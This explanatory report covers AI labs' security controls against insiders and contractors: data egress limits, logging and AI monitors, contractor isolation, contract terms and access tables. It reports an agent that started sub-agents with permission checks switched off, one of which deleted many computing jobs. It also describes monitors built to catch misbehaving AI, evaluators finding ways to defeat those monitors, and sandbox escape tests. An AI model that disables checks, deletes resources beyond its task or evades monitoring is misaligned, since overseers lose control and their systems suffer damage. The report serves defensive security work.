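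A very low limit on outgoing data suits research better than customer service. One megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, which is enough for only about 600 customers at once if each receives 50 tokens a second. A busy data centre needs a much higher limit, so its copies of a model are harder to protect this way than those used by researchers.

Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in May 2025. It hoped eventually to make them strict enough that an intruder would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. Imposing them had already forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. By August 2026, it had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic to unapproved destinations. OpenAI had described the same rule for its research computers in 2024.

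### Logging prompts and outputs

Logs of what people ask a model and what it answers can reveal misuse that involves no stolen files, and are most useful if somebody reads them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's AI monitors checked a quarter of the significant actions taken by its common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools and 0.02% of most of the rest. Researchers then read about 50 suspicious cases a week.

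These monitors mainly check for misbehaving AI, but the same records could expose a misbehaving employee. If an employee makes 100 harmful requests, a monitor that checks a random 0.2% of requests has an 18% chance of checking at least one of them. A monitor that checks 25% is almost certain to check several. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

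Logging also fails where it has exceptions. An Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It thinks the agent made an honest mistake, but has no record to confirm this.

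A lab with researchers on several continents needs people who can respond quickly to safety alerts at any hour. Under rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, its monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous behaviour by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

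Logs do not record conversations in a pub or photos of a screen taken with a phone. They must also be kept secret themselves. A complete record of researchers' prompts would contain many of the lab's best ideas, so anyone who reads the logs needs at least as much supervision as the researchers.

### Separate environments for each contractor

If a lab gives each contractor separate credentials and an isolated workspace, rather than putting them all on a shared platform, a breach at one firm doesn't expose another's material, and the lab can cut off one firm without stopping the others' work.

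The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes two failures on the platforms where outside workers rate and test Claude. In one, a few workers at data-labelling firms used a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. The key worked on models outside their assigned tasks, including Mythos Preview. This appears to be the case that Bloomberg reported. A key limited to one project's models would have been of little use. After an outside tip, Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes.

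The other failure lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and affected far more people. A setting intended for internal use switched off both the filters that stop Claude helping with biological weapons and the record of suspicious exchanges. Outside firms had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had access without these safeguards, but Anthropic later judged that many of those firms could not have screened out even some of the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

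When Anthropic searched the old conversations, its software flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. The company was fortunate to have kept the conversations, because the original flags no longer existed.

A separate workspace would not have helped if it had the same wrong setting, but a simple daily test would have. A program logs in as a contractor and asks a question that the filters should block. If it gets an answer, the lab knows within a day that something is broken.

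*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written with support from Google, distinguishes six types of access that evaluators may need, ranging from sending questions to a model to working with its internals, its training data or the computers that run it. It recommends matching the safeguards to the type of access. An evaluator testing whether Claude will explain how to make a poison only needs to send questions and read the answers, so the lab has no reason to share the weights. An evaluator who does need the weights can work on the lab's equipment.

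### What the contract should require

A lab can't impose these controls on another company's computers unless the contract lets it. In its 2025 report, Anthropic required partners that host its models to have equivalent protection, including audit logs, defences against insiders and approval by several people. To know whether a partner complies, the lab needs audit rights that let it inspect the logs, test the defences without warning and interview staff. It also needs to see how the partner vets its workers. Anthropic's experience with its data-labelling firms shows how little a lab may know if it leaves vetting to them.

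Contracts for testing dangerous abilities should require verified isolation before testing starts, as Anthropic's new rules for testing partners already do. The company also asks partners to keep API keys outside the test environment and to have the model try to escape it, under close human supervision and without internet access. Partners are also asked to confirm that each exercise is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look for another one. Anthropic prefers an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" to telling the model it has no internet access, because the instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access.

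The contract should set a deadline, in hours, for reporting incidents and specify who must be told. Anthropic took three days to notify Irregular and the affected organisations of the first incidents it found. European data-protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a serious breach to a regulator, so a lab could reasonably demand a first warning from its contractor within 24 hours. The deadline should run from the first credible suspicion, because a firm that waits for certainty may take weeks to report. The contract should also let the firm warn its other customers about a shared fault without naming the lab. Several labs used Irregular's tests, and such a warning could have helped them search their own records sooner.

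Subcontracting can undo all these controls, so the contract should name every firm and country involved, require the lab's permission for changes, and apply the same security terms to each firm.

Finally, a worker's access has to end when their work does. Hurel and colleagues list access that outlasts its purpose among their seven categories of risk. Suppose a contractor has 1,000 workers and 30% leave each year. If the lab takes 30 days to close their accounts, then at any given time about 25 people who no longer work there can still log in. If it takes one day, the average is less than one person. Accounts that expire automatically are safer still, because they don't depend on the contractor remembering to report a departure.

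Enforcing these terms in a foreign court could take years, and a small contractor may have no money to pay damages. The contract can give the lab quicker remedies, such as withholding payment and suspending access while it investigates. However, the lab should not punish a contractor for reporting an incident promptly, or the contractor may hide the next one.

### What the controls cost

OpenAI's tighter security in 2025 shows how such controls affect research. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources. It describes a system called "tenting", under which only people admitted to a project can see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI had used tenting for o1, a model it developed in 2024. The company also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas and disconnected some systems from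 outside networks. Wilkins adds in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that the company restricted where staff could discuss sensitive work.

Tenting is one of the few controls that protect insights, but it slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. "You either had everything or nothing," said one person who spoke to the newspaper, who added that access had since become better matched to people's work. All-or-nothing access is likely to be hardest on staff overseas, because a researcher in London who is shut out of a project has to message its manager and wait, while one in San Francisco can argue in person.

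Staff who can't do their jobs within the rules look for ways round them, such as borrowing a colleague's login or moving files to a less protected system. OpenAI recognised in 2024 that research sometimes needs exceptions, with other safeguards to compensate. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing its exceptions among its next steps. An exception with an owner and an end date is safer than a secret workaround.

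The labs have published better figures on the resources needed to control models than on those needed to control staff. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. After the Hugging Face breach, the company also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Anthropic's product teams stopped developing most new features for a time in 2026 so that people could work on security. These figures are a poor guide to what it would cost to monitor an office in Bengaluru, because checking who opened a file costs far less than having one AI read another's reasoning.

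### Does monitoring catch insiders?

Monitoring has a mixed record in the known cases. Log reviews uncovered the alleged leak at xAI and some of the misuse at Coinbase's contractor, but Google's software missed Ding's early uploads. No frontier lab appears to have published how many insiders its monitoring has caught, and no lab can know how many went undetected.

Anthropic's tests of an AI monitor for its coding agents illustrate the difficulty of monitoring. In February 2026 the monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks designed to be subtle. In real use it raised about 10,000 alerts a week, which other software reduced to around 20 records for a researcher to read, none of which showed a serious attack. The METR evaluator who tried to defeat the company's monitoring found several new weaknesses, and a human insider who knows how the monitoring works might do the same.

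False alarms are a bigger problem when the suspects are people. Suppose 0.05% of a lab's 5,000 employees steal something in a given year, and its monitoring catches 90% of thieves but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The monitoring would flag about two thieves and 50 innocent people. If the lab set the system to flag staff abroad more readily, more of the innocent people flagged would be abroad, whether or not staff there were more likely to steal.

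Research on other workplaces suggests that monitoring does modest harm to morale. In 2022 the psychologists Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar combined dozens of studies of electronic monitoring. Monitored employees performed no better. They were slightly less satisfied and more stressed, and they behaved slightly worse towards their employers, but these correlations were only around 0.1. Much of the monitoring in such studies measures how hard people work, which may annoy them more than a record of who opened the model weights.

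Lower trust could still weaken security, because colleagues catch a lot of wrongdoing. In a 2024 study of 1,921 cases of workplace fraud, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips exposed 43%, more than three times as many as any other method. Fraud differs from espionage, but a lab would lose warnings if staff saw the security team as an enemy. This is a reason to monitor access to weights and secrets closely without tracking keystrokes or working hours. It also helps to tell employees what the lab records, apply the same rules in every office, and let them raise safety concerns with someone who doesn't investigate leaks.

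### Matching access to each arrangement

With these controls, a lab can reasonably give people in the same job similar access wherever they work, with two exceptions. It should keep copies of unreleased weights in as few places as possible, and it should restrict access where the host government is likely to coerce staff or where export law forbids it. Who employs someone matters more than which country they work in, because a lab can manage its own employees' devices and close their accounts itself, but must rely on a contractor to do some of this for the contractor's staff.

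| Arrangement | Access it can reasonably have | What the lab should normally withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Own staff at home | Code and unreleased models needed for the job; for a few people, temporary access to weights with a second approval | Permanent permission to copy weights; secrets of unrelated projects |
| Own staff abroad | The same code and models for the same job, through a narrow interface to home servers | Local copies of unreleased weights; approval of weight access by two people in the same office |
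| Contractor at home | One project's data and tools; for evaluators, an unreleased model through a monitored connection or on the lab's equipment | Weights, unless a test needs them and takes place on the lab's equipment; other contractors' material |
| Contractor abroad | The same project access, once the lab has checked export rules, subcontractors and the isolation of any test systems | Weights; models with reduced safeguards, unless the lab can watch the work live and stop it |
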